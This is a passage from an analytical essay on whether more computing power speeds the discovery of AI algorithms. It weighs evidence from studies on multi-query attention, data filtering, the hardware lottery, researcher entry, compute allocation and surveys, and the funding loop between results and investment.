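The argument seems right, but a gain of 100 is less noticeable than it sounds. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. A method with a gain of g then cuts that part by a fraction 1 − g^(−0.05), which is 5 percent for a gain of 3 and 21 percent for a gain of 100. A gain 33 times as large therefore produces a cut only about four times as large. Researchers also have to think of a method and build it before they can measure its advantage, and a laboratory that uses its compute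 on large runs tries fewer ideas.

Larger models have another benefit that Forethought does not discuss. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are unusually sensitive to their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts, such as the size of each training step. In a model with 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly drawn settings came close to the best possible result, compared with 28.1 percent in a model with 134 million. Someone who tries ten random settings therefore has a 56 percent chance of finding a good one in the smaller model and a 96 percent chance in the larger. Because a good idea looks bad when tested with bad settings, researchers who choose settings poorly are less likely to reject a good idea if they test it on a larger model, even when the method's advantage doesn't grow with model size.

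Yet the same paper has the best evidence that small experiments can be enough. The original Transformer of 2017 normalized its signals after each block of calculation, while a 2018 design normalized them before each block. A 2019 study found that the new placement was mostly better, but that the old one was better for translation with plenty of data. The question stayed open until a theoretical analysis in 2020. Lourie and colleagues reached the modern answer, normalization before each block, using models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Their 1,535 training runs used roughly as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model.

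They still had to use judgement, because under one way of fitting the trends, the old placement overtakes the new one at sizes beyond those they tested. They preferred the new one partly because the old one had been harder to tune at every step. It also helped that they already knew which answer the field had settled on.

Tom Davidson, who helped introduce the compute-equivalent gain, has argued that researchers don't need constant access to the largest runs because they can extrapolate from smaller experiments. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) replies that "small" no longer means what it did. A small experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to show effects that an independent researcher would miss. If so, Davidson and Josephson can both be right about the leading laboratories, and Forethought's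 argument applies mainly to everyone else.

### Multi-query attention, a benefit that people could measure early

Josephson gives multi-query attention as an example of a method that looks poor in small models. A Transformer relies on attention, a calculation in which each word draws on the words before it. Several "heads" do this in parallel, and each head stores its own numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier word. To write each new word, the model has to fetch all these numbers from memory. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values, so a model with eight heads stores only an eighth as many numbers.

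According to Josephson, the benefits were "not immediately apparent" in 2019 because people tested the method on small models, which rarely ran short of memory. Sanderson, Josephson and their colleagues measured a compute-equivalent gain of 0.673 with about 50 million parameters and 0.931 with about 110 million. A gain below 1 means the method wastes training compute. The second figure is doubtful, though, because they also report that the larger model ended with a slightly lower loss than the ordinary version (3.535 against 3.542), which implies a gain of at least 1 by their own definition.

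These measurements cover training, but multi-query attention is meant to make writing faster. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019), which proposed the method, measured writing speed on a translation model with 211 million parameters that took about two hours to train on 32 processor cores. With multi-query attention, the model's quality dropped slightly, and the time to write each token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Shazeer could also predict the improvement mathematically. For a text of n tokens and a model of width d, the amount of memory traffic per arithmetic operation includes a term n/d, and sharing the keys and values among h heads reduces that term to n/(dh).

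Anyone who timed a small model generating text could see the benefit of multi-query attention. The benefit mattered more later, as models and the texts they handled grew and memory became a bottleneck. More compute made this known method more valuable, and large models probably sped up its adoption, but the method is a poor example of compute leading to a discovery.

### Data filtering, which helps until compute is plentiful

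Developers of language models usually discard low-quality web pages before training. Small experiments support this practice, but experiments with more compute may not. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept half the text and the strictest kept 2.1 percent. They then trained progressively larger models for progressively longer. The unfiltered text gave the worst results of the six datasets when compute was low, but the best at the highest level of compute.

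A strict filter leaves few pages, so a model trained with plenty of compute goes over the same ones repeatedly. It can then learn more from the discarded pages than from another pass through the good ones. Larger models are also better at handling low-quality text. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with randomly shuffled words to the training data, a model with 330 million parameters even improved. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already reported a similar reversal in models that match images with text. The strictest filter did best on a small compute budget but was no longer best with 20 times as much compute.

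Mohri and colleagues project that training on unfiltered text would start to outperform training on text filtered with RefinedWeb, a widely used filter, at around 10^30 FLOP for their full Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens. This is about 2,000 times the compute they estimate for the largest training runs. The exact figure is very uncertain because they extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is scarce.

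They found the reversal with far less than 10^30 FLOP because they shrank the data along with the compute. After about one pass through the smallest sample, a model with a billion parameters did better on unfiltered text than on the RefinedWeb version. One such run takes around 4 × 10^18 FLOP, little more than an hour at the peak speed of an H100, though their whole series of experiments took far more. A less careful researcher with the same machine would have tested filters on an ample supply of text and concluded that filtering always helps. This fits Forethought's view that compute and judgement can replace each other, since a university group had to know what to hold constant to find a result that a laboratory with 10^30 FLOP could find by chance.

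### The hardware lottery

The "bitter lesson" in that title comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Mohri and colleagues use the phrase for a pattern in which hand-designed rules win at small scale but lose at larger scale to simpler methods that make better use of compute. Brown and Fogelson similarly say that plentiful compute encourages algorithms that exploit it. Neither group specifies which kind of compute is plentiful, which matters because a chip that is very fast at one kind of calculation can be slow at another.

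Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas often win because they suit the available machines and software, not because they are better. Her modern example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors and similar chips, which are optimized for multiplying large tables of numbers.

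Suppose a new method reaches the same result as the standard one with a third as many operations, but the chip performs those operations at a tenth of the speed. The method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 when measured in FLOP, but it takes more than three times as long to run, so most researchers would give up on it. Buying ten times as many of the same chips wouldn't change the comparison. The extra chips would make the standard method easier to extend and its results more impressive, so the better idea would become harder to notice.

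FlashAttention speeds up training by arranging the attention calculation to suit a graphics processor's memory. When Sanderson and colleagues tested it, it barely changed the number of training steps a model needed, but it cut the training time of their larger model from 484 minutes to 320. Programmers rarely adapt an unusual method to the hardware this carefully, so it tends to perform worse in early tests than it could.

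The bias also reinforces itself, because manufacturers prefer to design chips for methods that already have customers. According to Hooker, designing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. She admits it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware, and capsule networks may simply not be very good. Still, Forethought's argument may therefore apply only to methods whose advantage grows on the chips people already have, which larger runs make easier to notice. For other methods, more compute of the usual kind may delay discovery, and more kinds of machines would help more than additional machines of the same kind.

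### Whether researchers are really waiting for their machines

Better feedback speeds up discovery only if researchers are short of it. Critics of the compute argument say that thinking up an experiment, coding it and analysing the results take much longer than running it. One thought experiment compares sending a stock of H100s back to 2008 with sending the paper that introduced the Transformer. People with the paper could have made a lot of progress on the machines they had, or built better ones for the purpose, while people with only the chips might have needed many years to work out what to run.

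If a researcher spends eight days on thinking, coding and analysis for every two days of running experiments, infinitely fast machines would shorten the cycle only from ten days to eight, which supports the critics' argument.

This is a good reason not to expect much from running experiments faster, but a weaker reason to doubt the benefit of running more experiments or larger ones. A researcher who has written the code can run it with 500 settings almost as easily as with five. A large run can save both people's time and machine time, as in the invented example above, where two large runs replace 502 small ones.

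The eight days are not fixed, either. Researchers spend some of that time working around inadequate machines, as the programmers of IBM's GF11 did. AI is also changing the proportions. Lourie and colleagues used AI coding assistants to help write and run some of their experiments. If such tools cut the eight days to two, infinitely fast machines would then double the pace of research.

The thought experiment compares more compute with a finished answer. The answer is obviously better than a faster way to look for it, but nobody in 2008 had that choice.

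### Compute that researchers left unused

By 2018 there was some good evidence for another objection, that researchers didn't behave as if they were short of compute. In October 2017 Stanford University opened a contest to train neural networks as quickly and cheaply as possible. The first entry for ImageNet took ten days and cost $1,112. Within a year a team from fast.ai, a small research group, did it in 18 minutes for $35, and more slowly for as little as $14. Much of the improvement came from newer chips and more of them. But on one type of machine with eight graphics processors, the time fell from 15 hours to 3 in four months, mainly through techniques that were already known. Researchers also commonly chose hyperparameters by trying every combination on a grid, although more efficient search methods existed. If compute had been holding them back, they would presumably have used it more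 efficiently.

Part of the drop in training time from 15 hours to 3 came from switching to a shorter number format that the newest chips handled much faster, so not all of it reflects earlier neglect. The switch can't explain the whole drop, because training time on one of Google's chips, which used a short format from the start, also fell from 12.5 hours to under 3.

A better reply is that researchers who waste compute show that it is cheap relative to their time, but more of it could still be useful. The contest also concerned a problem that researchers had largely solved. Training an ImageNet classifier took about a ten-thousandth of the compute behind AlphaGo, the program that Google's DeepMind built to beat the best human Go players. DeepMind did use an efficient method to choose AlphaGo's hyperparameters. People working near the limit of their machines seem to have economized on compute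 more than people working far below it.

A language model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics processor, yet Lourie and colleagues say that few researchers ever ran the search needed to get reliable trends from models of that size. The trend was too noisy to use with 16 settings per model size but accurate with 256. Many groups had enough compute for the extra runs but apparently didn't know they were worth doing, and they wouldn't have learned this just from having more compute.

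The value of extra compute has also changed over time. In a remark that Willison (2024) reproduced, Karpathy recalled that in about 2011 progress seemed to depend on better algorithms. If someone had offered him a computer ten times as big, he said, "I'm not sure what I would have even used it for". AlexNet demonstrated one use the following year. Karpathy changed his mind in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a language model got better at a wide range of tasks simply by being larger, and he now says he would know exactly what to do with the bigger computer. The GPT-3 experiment was possible only because an algorithm worth scaling up already existed.

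## How compute affects who enters the field and what they work on

AlexNet and GPT-3 changed what people chose to work on, as well as what they knew about neural networks. Researcher entry, another of Brown and Fogelson's mechanisms, should speed up discovery if more people searching for methods find them sooner. A laboratory with a large machine may produce a result that persuades outsiders to join the field, but the machines they can use then limit what they can try. Those machines usually belong to other organizations, so there may be enough compute to attract newcomers but too little for them to do much.

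### The rush into deep learning

The shift to deep learning (neural networks with many layers) is easiest to date in the annual ImageNet contest. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, AlexNet was the only one in 2012, and nearly all the entries were deep learning models by 2014. Research papers changed more slowly. *Citations Are Late* (2026) reports that the share of computer vision papers relying on hand-designed rules for describing images fell from 45 percent in 2010 to 1 percent in 2019, while the share for deep convolutional networks rose from zero to about 79 percent. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) found that deep learning had gained ground since 2012 in virtually every computer science subject it covered, not just vision.

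These figures mix people who changed methods with people who were new to the field. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at the top machine learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. Those who had been successful, or who belonged to established teams, were slower to change direction. Scientists who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers, but after 2012 their work had less impact. The paper suggests that deep learning made the leaders' expertise less valuable, which gave researchers of lower status an opening. If so, AlexNet's success did more to create that opening than to convert the established experts.

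In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that submissions to ICLR, a deep learning conference founded in 2013, grew 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025. The number of authors grew 25-fold, so the growth came from more people rather than more papers per person. Similarly, the number of people posting computer science papers on arXiv, where researchers share papers before formal publication, rose from about 156,000 in 2021 to about 309,000 in 2025. AI subjects accounted for roughly 70 percent of the long-run growth in computer science papers.

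About three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Of those who first posted in 2024, about 26,000 had previously published only outside computer science, and three-quarters of that group came from engineering or from medicine and the life sciences. The number of people arriving each year from outside computer science grew about 20-fold over the period, while the number who had already published in the field grew about sevenfold.

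The number of people looking for new algorithms probably grew much less than this. Computer scientists became more likely to post preprints during these years, so their papers on arXiv multiplied by 12.3 between 2010 and 2023 while formal publications in the subject only doubled. Some apparent newcomers were therefore computer scientists who had begun posting preprints. Many others contributed little, at least as measured by their share of papers. If each paper is divided equally among its authors, people who had arrived since 2021 averaged a third of a paper in 2025. More than half of the people who posted in 2021 posted nothing in computer science in 2025. A doctor who joins a team that uses a neural network to read scans also counts as a newcomer, but may not be looking for a better network.

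Conference records have a similar weakness. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) found that established language researchers sent a larger share of their papers to general machine learning conferences after large language models became popular, an increase of 8.6 percentage points. Changes in where people customarily publish explained more of this shift than changes in topic did.

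### Whether compute drew them in

After 2012, researchers had better results, larger datasets and faster chips, and companies were eager to hire them. Publication records don't include salaries, so they can't show how many people entered the field for the pay. They are also little help in determining whether people were drawn by compute or by fashion, since someone who joined because others did leaves the same record as someone who joined after studying AlexNet's error rate.

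One way around this is to study the effects of an unexpected event. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, point out that hardly anyone expected graphics processors to be so useful for deep learning. Research organizations could not have prepared for AlexNet's success, so later changes in who took part in the field are more likely to be a consequence of it than a continuation of earlier plans. This is a good argument that AlexNet's success caused some of the entry into the field, but a weaker argument that compute did, because AlexNet showed the value of the chips, the labelled photographs and the then-unfashionable method all at once.

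Other accounts explain the field's growth differently. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, attributes the rapid growth of deep learning to both data and computing power. *From inference to prediction* (2026) attributes the growth after 2015 to technical advances that made deeper networks easier to train. Those advances are largely algorithms, so on this account better algorithms attracted researchers as well as resulting from their work. According to Future Jobs Canada, Canadian researchers asked for far more time on shared processors, including graphics processors, between 2012 and 2019, but this doesn't show whether the availability of machines drew them into the field or they wanted machines because they had already entered it.

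Plentiful compute is clearly not enough by itself. Physicists have had supercomputers for decades, but by Li and colleagues' growth rates, AI papers on arXiv multiplied about 25 times as much as physics papers between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. (Part of that gap is again the new habit of posting preprints, which physicists already had.)

The people who entered the field after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had very different machines from the people who built it, which makes this wave of entry more informative. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers eight leading conferences. The share of accepted papers on foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, rose from 2 percent in 2022 to 10 percent in 2023 and 35 percent in 2024. The number of graphics processors (GPUs) used for a typical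 paper stayed roughly the same, with a median of four. Only 13 percent of the papers dealt with the initial training of a model, while 49 percent dealt with running a finished one.

Compute seems to have attracted these researchers indirectly, through what others had demonstrated with it. They did not need their own large machine, because they could download a finished model or pay to use one. This supports Brown and Fogelson's mechanism, but it also shows that researchers can enter the field without adding much to the search for better ways to train models. Their effect on discovery was probably not negligible, though, because Hao and colleagues classified 47 percent of the papers as work on algorithms, which includes new designs and training methods.

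### When scientists get less computer time than they need

It is harder to tell how researchers' own machines affect their work. People with more compute usually publish more, but they also tend to have more money, better colleagues and more promising projects. XSEDE, a network of supercomputers that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded until 2022, offers something closer to an experiment.

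*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) studied 711 projects that received time on the network between 2015 and 2022. Each applicant submitted a detailed plan with test runs. A committee of about 60 computational scientists then recommended how much time the project needed, without knowing how much was available or what other applicants had requested. Demand always exceeded supply, so every quarter the staff used a formula to cut the recommended amounts. The only facts about a project that the formula used were the recommended amount and the share of the project's funding that came from the NSF.

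Suppose, with invented numbers, that two chemistry projects each need a million units of time and have the same NSF funding. One applies in a quiet quarter and gets 95 percent of what it needs, while the other applies in a busy quarter and gets 75 percent. The difference comes from how much time other people needed, which has nothing to do with the quality of either project. Boudou and McKeon made this comparison across all the projects at once by fitting the equation

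ln(papers) = β₀ + β₁ · (allocated ÷ recommended) + β₂ · ln(recommended) + β₃ · (NSF share) + effects of field and starting year

in which β₁ measures what a project gains from receiving more of the time it needs. As one would expect if the cuts were close to random, the share a project received was unrelated to the lead scientist's seniority, institution, earlier papers or earlier citations. But the formula cut large recommendations more deeply than small ones. If the β₂ term doesn't fully capture how large projects differ from small ones, some of that difference will show up in β₁.

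The average project received 90 percent of the recommended computer time and produced 6.4 papers. An extra 10 percentage points led to 15 percent more papers, or roughly one more per project. This effect is surprisingly large, since going from 90 to 100 percent adds only 11 percent more time and no extra scientists. Part of the reason may be that a simulation cut short yields nothing worth publishing. The counting method may also matter, because Boudou and McKeon included only papers that acknowledged XSEDE or that scientists had reported to it. A team that lost time on the network and finished a paper on another machine would therefore appear less productive than it was. They argue, however, that few other machines could have handled the work.

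Scientists who received a larger share of the compute they needed also chose somewhat different topics. For each extra 10 percentage points of that share, the topics in a project's papers were about 5 percent less common in other scientists' work, and the average paper covered about 5 percent more topics.

The evidence that they chose newer topics is weaker. The average age of a project's topics did not change. Only the paper with the newest topics in each project shifted, towards topics about four years newer, and that result was statistically marginal. It may also be an artefact, because a project with more papers will tend to include one on newer topics by chance, and the controls that Boudou and McKeon list don't include the number of papers. The same problem affects their finding on citations, where the average did not change significantly and only each project's least-cited paper did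 worse. The shift towards less common topics is more convincing because it appears in the average.

These results may not fully apply to AI. The most common fields were materials research, biophysics and materials engineering, where a scientist often knows what to simulate and the computer run directly produces the result to publish. Boudou and McKeon counted papers, and very few papers contain an important new algorithm. They studied only projects that had already won approval, so they could not observe who entered a field. Nine in ten projects also received at least 59 percent of the computing time they needed, whereas Brown and Fogelson's argument concerns machines thousands of times faster than those available. The study is good evidence that researchers with slightly too little compute do less work and keep closer to common topics, but it provides almost no evidence about what they would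 do with far more than they had asked for.

### What AI researchers reported in 2022

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers on this question. For *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), it compiled a list of about 31,000 people in the United States who had published at leading AI conferences and journals or worked in AI roles in industry. Between spring and July 2022, 410 people completed the survey and another 123 completed part of it. Respondents made up less than 2 percent of the list, so they may not be typical. Of those who finished, two-thirds worked at universities and 29 percent in industry.

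Each person rated how important various factors had been to the success of their most significant recent project. Ninety percent called specialized knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute and 51 percent of unique data. When asked what they would spend the money on first if their budget doubled, 52 percent chose hiring researchers or programmers, and about a fifth chose compute.

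Gelles and colleagues also asked researchers how often a shortage had changed their plans in the previous two years. Forty-three percent had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76 percent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. Researchers rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

CSET's summary concludes that AI researchers "are not primarily or exclusively constrained by compute access", and that compute is not an all-purpose lever for promoting progress. This is a reasonable reading for the average researcher in 2022, and it counts against any claim that compute was the binding constraint on the whole field. However, the figures for talent and compute are a poor measure of which was scarcer, because respondents rated the two separately and every project needs skill, even one that also needs a supercomputer.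 The question about a doubled budget is better because it forces a choice, but doubling an ordinary grant would not buy a machine anywhere near as powerful as the one used to train GPT-3.

The ratings are also subject to survivorship bias, because people rated the most significant projects they had carried out, which excludes any they lacked the compute to start. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that these areas held several lifetimes of work. That person would report no shortage of compute, even though compute had determined what they worked on. Gelles and colleagues found that people who already used a lot of compute worried most about getting enough, particularly at universities. Heavy users may have picked topics that need large machines, or may have discovered more uses for the machines they had.

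### What has changed since the survey

The survey closed about four months before ChatGPT appeared, when foundation models accounted for only one in 50 accepted papers. Many respondents have probably since moved to work on language models, where compute matters more. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) states that the compute used to train notable AI models has doubled about every five months. At that rate, it would have grown almost 800-fold in the four years after the survey.

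University researchers have not kept up with companies in computing power. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for renting more in the cloud. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models that year, and Epoch AI identified none from a university.

Gelles and colleagues' respondents expected compute to become less important. Fifty-nine percent strongly agreed that it had driven progress in the previous decade, but only 40 percent strongly agreed that it would in the next. For better algorithms, the figure rose from 31 to 53 percent. The growth in training compute since then makes the expected decline in compute's importance look doubtful, although heavy use of compute doesn't prove that algorithms mattered less. AI coding assistants can now do some of the programming that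 respondents wanted to hire people for, so someone with a doubled budget has more reason to spend it on compute.

### The gap between universities and companies

Gelles and colleagues found no meaningful difference between academics and industry researchers in the GPU-hours behind their most compute-intensive projects. This finding can be consistent with the figures on notable models, because an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one, and most people who work on AI in companies don't train frontier models. The gap between academia and industry is mainly among the largest projects. In Hao and colleagues' sample, the median paper used four GPUs and the mean was 46, because a few papers used far more than the rest.

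A striking result can attract people to a field, but rising compute needs can then shut them out of its top level. Ahmed and Wahed argue that since 2012 elite universities have crowded less prestigious ones out of the leading AI conferences, partly because they have more compute. This is hard to reconcile with Bao and colleagues' account, in which deep learning gave lower-status researchers an opening. The most likely explanation is that status within a field is separate from an institution's wealth, so a little-known student at a rich university benefits from both the opening and the compute.

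Companies' lead has not grown steadily by every measure. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) found that 30 percent of the language researchers it analysed had an industry affiliation. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) counted language-model papers and found that companies such as Google and Microsoft led from 2019 into the early 2020s, but universities, especially in China and Singapore, had gained ground by 2024. The paper suggests that freely available models and collaboration with companies helped universities do this. Publishing many papers about language models is still much easier than training a leading model.

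Public compute reaches some of the people left out, but unevenly. According to Allen and Taufer, about 71 percent of the users of US national research computers from 2014 to 2023 worked at the most research-active universities, which used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A pilot for a national AI research resource supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. Gelles and colleagues warn that extra public compute may go mostly to people who already use a lot of it, since they are the most motivated to apply.

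All this may narrow the range of topics, but that is less certain. Allen and Taufer worry that universities will hire and invest where the large grants are, but they raise this as a question for further study. High costs could also have the opposite effect, by pushing people without large machines into neglected areas. But Boudou and McKeon found that the scientists they studied moved closer to common topics when they had less computer time. That was a small cut to an approved project, however, and someone who can't afford to train a large language model at all may react differently.

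### GPUs, publication and citations

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large machines are essential to influential research by comparing computing power with citations for papers from three leading conferences on language processing. The sample was 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025. For the 5,360 that stated both the type and number of their GPUs, the study measured computing power as the number of GPUs multiplied by the chip's peak speed. The median rose from 91 trillion FLOP per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, a little more than the peak speed of one H100. Newer chips accounted for much of the increase, and only 12 percent of the 2025 papers that gave a number used nine GPUs or more.

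Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the 20 percent with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 percent of the total computing capability but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. Of these papers, 14.5 percent were in the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1 percent of the others. After adjusting for topic, year, conference and team size, Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times the capability ranked 3.5 percentage points higher in citations. Adding hardware to the statistical model explained less than half a percent more of the variation. With another way of ranking citations, the difference was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

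Hao and colleagues likewise found that a paper's citations were only modestly related to the number of GPUs it used, and more strongly related to their combined speed. They also found that papers rejected from ICLR had used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that hardware would be nearly useless for predicting a decision.

These results are good evidence that people with modest machines can do work that others value. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger than the measured one, though, because papers often report hardware inaccurately. When Hao and colleagues asked 140 first authors how many GPUs they had used, 46 percent gave a higher number than their paper did and 15 percent a lower one. Errors like these usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. Chen and colleagues also knew only the size of the machine, not how long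 it ran.

Adjusting for topic also removes an important effect of compute, its influence on what researchers choose to study. Chen and colleagues found the most powerful hardware in work on language modelling, code and AI agents, and the least powerful in older subjects such as syntax and sentiment analysis. If a researcher gets more GPUs and therefore moves from syntax to language modelling, a comparison within topics can't capture that change. The sample also excludes the technical reports in which companies describe their largest models.

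Counting GPUs also misses researchers who use a company's model over the internet. Their papers may report no hardware, although every experiment runs on the company's chips. They can study how the model behaves without owning a GPU, but they usually can't retrain it from scratch to test a different design.

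## How results attract money, and what earlier budgets could have bought

Universities now depend on companies' chips partly because earlier results convinced managers and investors that buying huge numbers of chips would pay off. Two of Brown and Fogelson's five mechanisms, earlier practical use and more investment, rely on this kind of persuasion. Together they form a loop in which a good result attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for the compute and staff that produce the next result. If the loop is strong, slightly more compute in 1970 might have led to much more by 1990.

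### How the loop multiplies a gain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory gets an extra $100 million of compute. The results bring in $40 million of revenue and new investment, and the laboratory spends half of that on compute. The second round is therefore worth $20 million, a fraction g = 0.2 of the first. If every later round returns the same fraction of the round before it, the total in millions of dollars is

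100 × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = 100 / (1 − g)

which comes to $125 million. If the results bring in $160 million instead, g is 0.8 and the total is $500 million. When g equals 1, every round is as large as the first, so the total keeps growing for as long as the rounds continue. When g is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and growth is exponential until the laboratory runs short of customers, electricity or chips.

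The rounds also take time. If it takes two years to publish a result, raise money on it and install new machines, the first five rounds take a decade. With g at 0.8, they deliver only about two-thirds of the $500 million.

The total measures compute, not discoveries. The loop can only multiply the effect that compute has on discovery through other routes, such as better experiments. If researchers learned nothing about new methods from extra compute, a g of 0.8 would just let them run five times as many uninformative experiments.

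### Training compute before and after 2012

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. From 1952 to 2011, training compute doubled every 19.6 months, or grew about 1.5-fold a year. From 2012 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months, or grew 4.3-fold a year. These annual rates are calculated as 2^(12/d), where d is the doubling time in months.

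Better hardware can account for most of the earlier growth in computation. According to Thompson and colleagues, computers improved about 50,000-fold in the decades before graphics processors, and neural networks used proportionally more computation, so the cost of running them stayed roughly the same. Results therefore attracted little extra money in that period. After 2012, much of the growth came from running more machines for longer. Thompson and colleagues put that growth at tenfold a year up to 2019, but Sevilla and colleagues' lower figure is probably better, because a well-known earlier estimate of similarly fast growth used only 15 systems. Epoch AI also attributes most of the increase since 2010 to higher spending.

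This is roughly consistent with AlexNet's success setting off the loop, but the timing isn't exact. Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump, and their results hardly changed when they started the fast period in 2010 instead of 2012, so spending may have begun to accelerate before AlexNet. Corporate money is easier to see from late 2015, when large companies began to train models such as AlphaGo with 10 to 100 times the compute of other milestone systems. All these figures cover only finished models, so the trend in experimental compute may have differed.

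### Disappointing results and lost funding

Poor results can also drive money away. By 1964 the US government agencies that funded machine translation research were worried about its slow progress, and set up a committee, ALPAC, to review it. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and cost twice as much. According to Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*, the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years, and an interest in the subject became "almost shameful". IBM built Candide 22 years after the report.

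ALPAC is good evidence that a field can lose funding over poor results, but much weaker evidence that more compute would have prevented the loss. Translation programs of the time relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules, so a faster computer would mostly have produced the same poor translations faster.

In AI more broadly, money did not always follow results. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributes the generous budgets of the 1960s to military spending after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the smaller ones of the 1970s to the aftermath of the Vietnam War. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* gives a slightly different account, in which the promise of AI had faded by the 1970s and the field got by on old hardware while nuclear weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers. Disappointment and politics probably both contributed to the decline, and it is hard to say how much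 of it better results would have prevented.

The link from money to compute and staff is easier to document. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, turned AI from a few small projects into a large field after 1962. When the agency gave Stanford more money in 1965, the university upgraded its computers and started five large team projects.

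But some important work came before the large budgets. In 1957 John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started their AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. With these modest resources, McCarthy developed LISP, a programming language that AI researchers used for decades. Early success was evidently not enough to keep every funder. IBM's own researchers had helped to found the field, but the company lost interest in AI around 1960, when an internal report argued against broad support.

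### Better algorithms also attract money

Algorithmic progress can increase spending as well as result from it. Epoch AI made this argument in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Epoch AI expected spending to rise, while many commentators expected demand for chips to fall because laboratories could now do the same work with fewer of them. Better methods, Epoch AI argued, increase what a company can expect from a very large training run, which makes the run more attractive. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers buy more of them, particularly where AI can replace human labour.

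Whether spending on AI rises when its price falls depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy, not the elasticity between researchers and compute. If this elasticity is σ and AI is a small part of the economy, multiplying the price of AI by p multiplies spending on it by roughly p^(1−σ). Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance to about a third each year. If prices fell by the same factor, spending would triple with σ = 2 but shrink by 42 percent with σ = 0.5.

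Spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era while algorithms were improving quickly, so better algorithms don't always reduce spending. They didn't necessarily cause the increase, since chips also got better and investors had seen what larger models could do. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the cost of compute was plummeting but usage was growing faster, so total spending kept rising. Axios calls this a classic Jevons paradox, after the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource when they can use it more efficiently. Epoch AI warns against treating the paradox as a law, because better fuel economy in cars, for example, has mostly saved money.

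Because results attract money, the historical record is much harder to interpret. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so its discovery gave companies a good reason to build larger machines, which then helped people find further methods. Attributing all of those later methods to compute overlooks the algorithm that prompted the spending.

It would help to find cases where money arrived for reasons unrelated to new algorithms. The Sputnik-era budgets come close, since the military was not reacting to one. They supported many new methods, including STRIPS, a planning system that grew out of work on the robot Shakey, but few of the methods behind today's language models. Money seems to have sped up discovery in the directions researchers already favoured.

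### The loop in 2026

Revenue from practical use now pays for a large share of the compute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $16.95 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In 2025, the company expected expenses of about $9.7 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI's estimates from press reports, so investors had to cover most of the difference.

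The value of g depends on how much extra revenue an extra dollar of compute brings in. Company accounts give only totals, so dividing $10 billion by $17 billion doesn't give g. Revenue also depends on algorithms, competitors and sales staff. Even the totals haven't improved steadily. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss.

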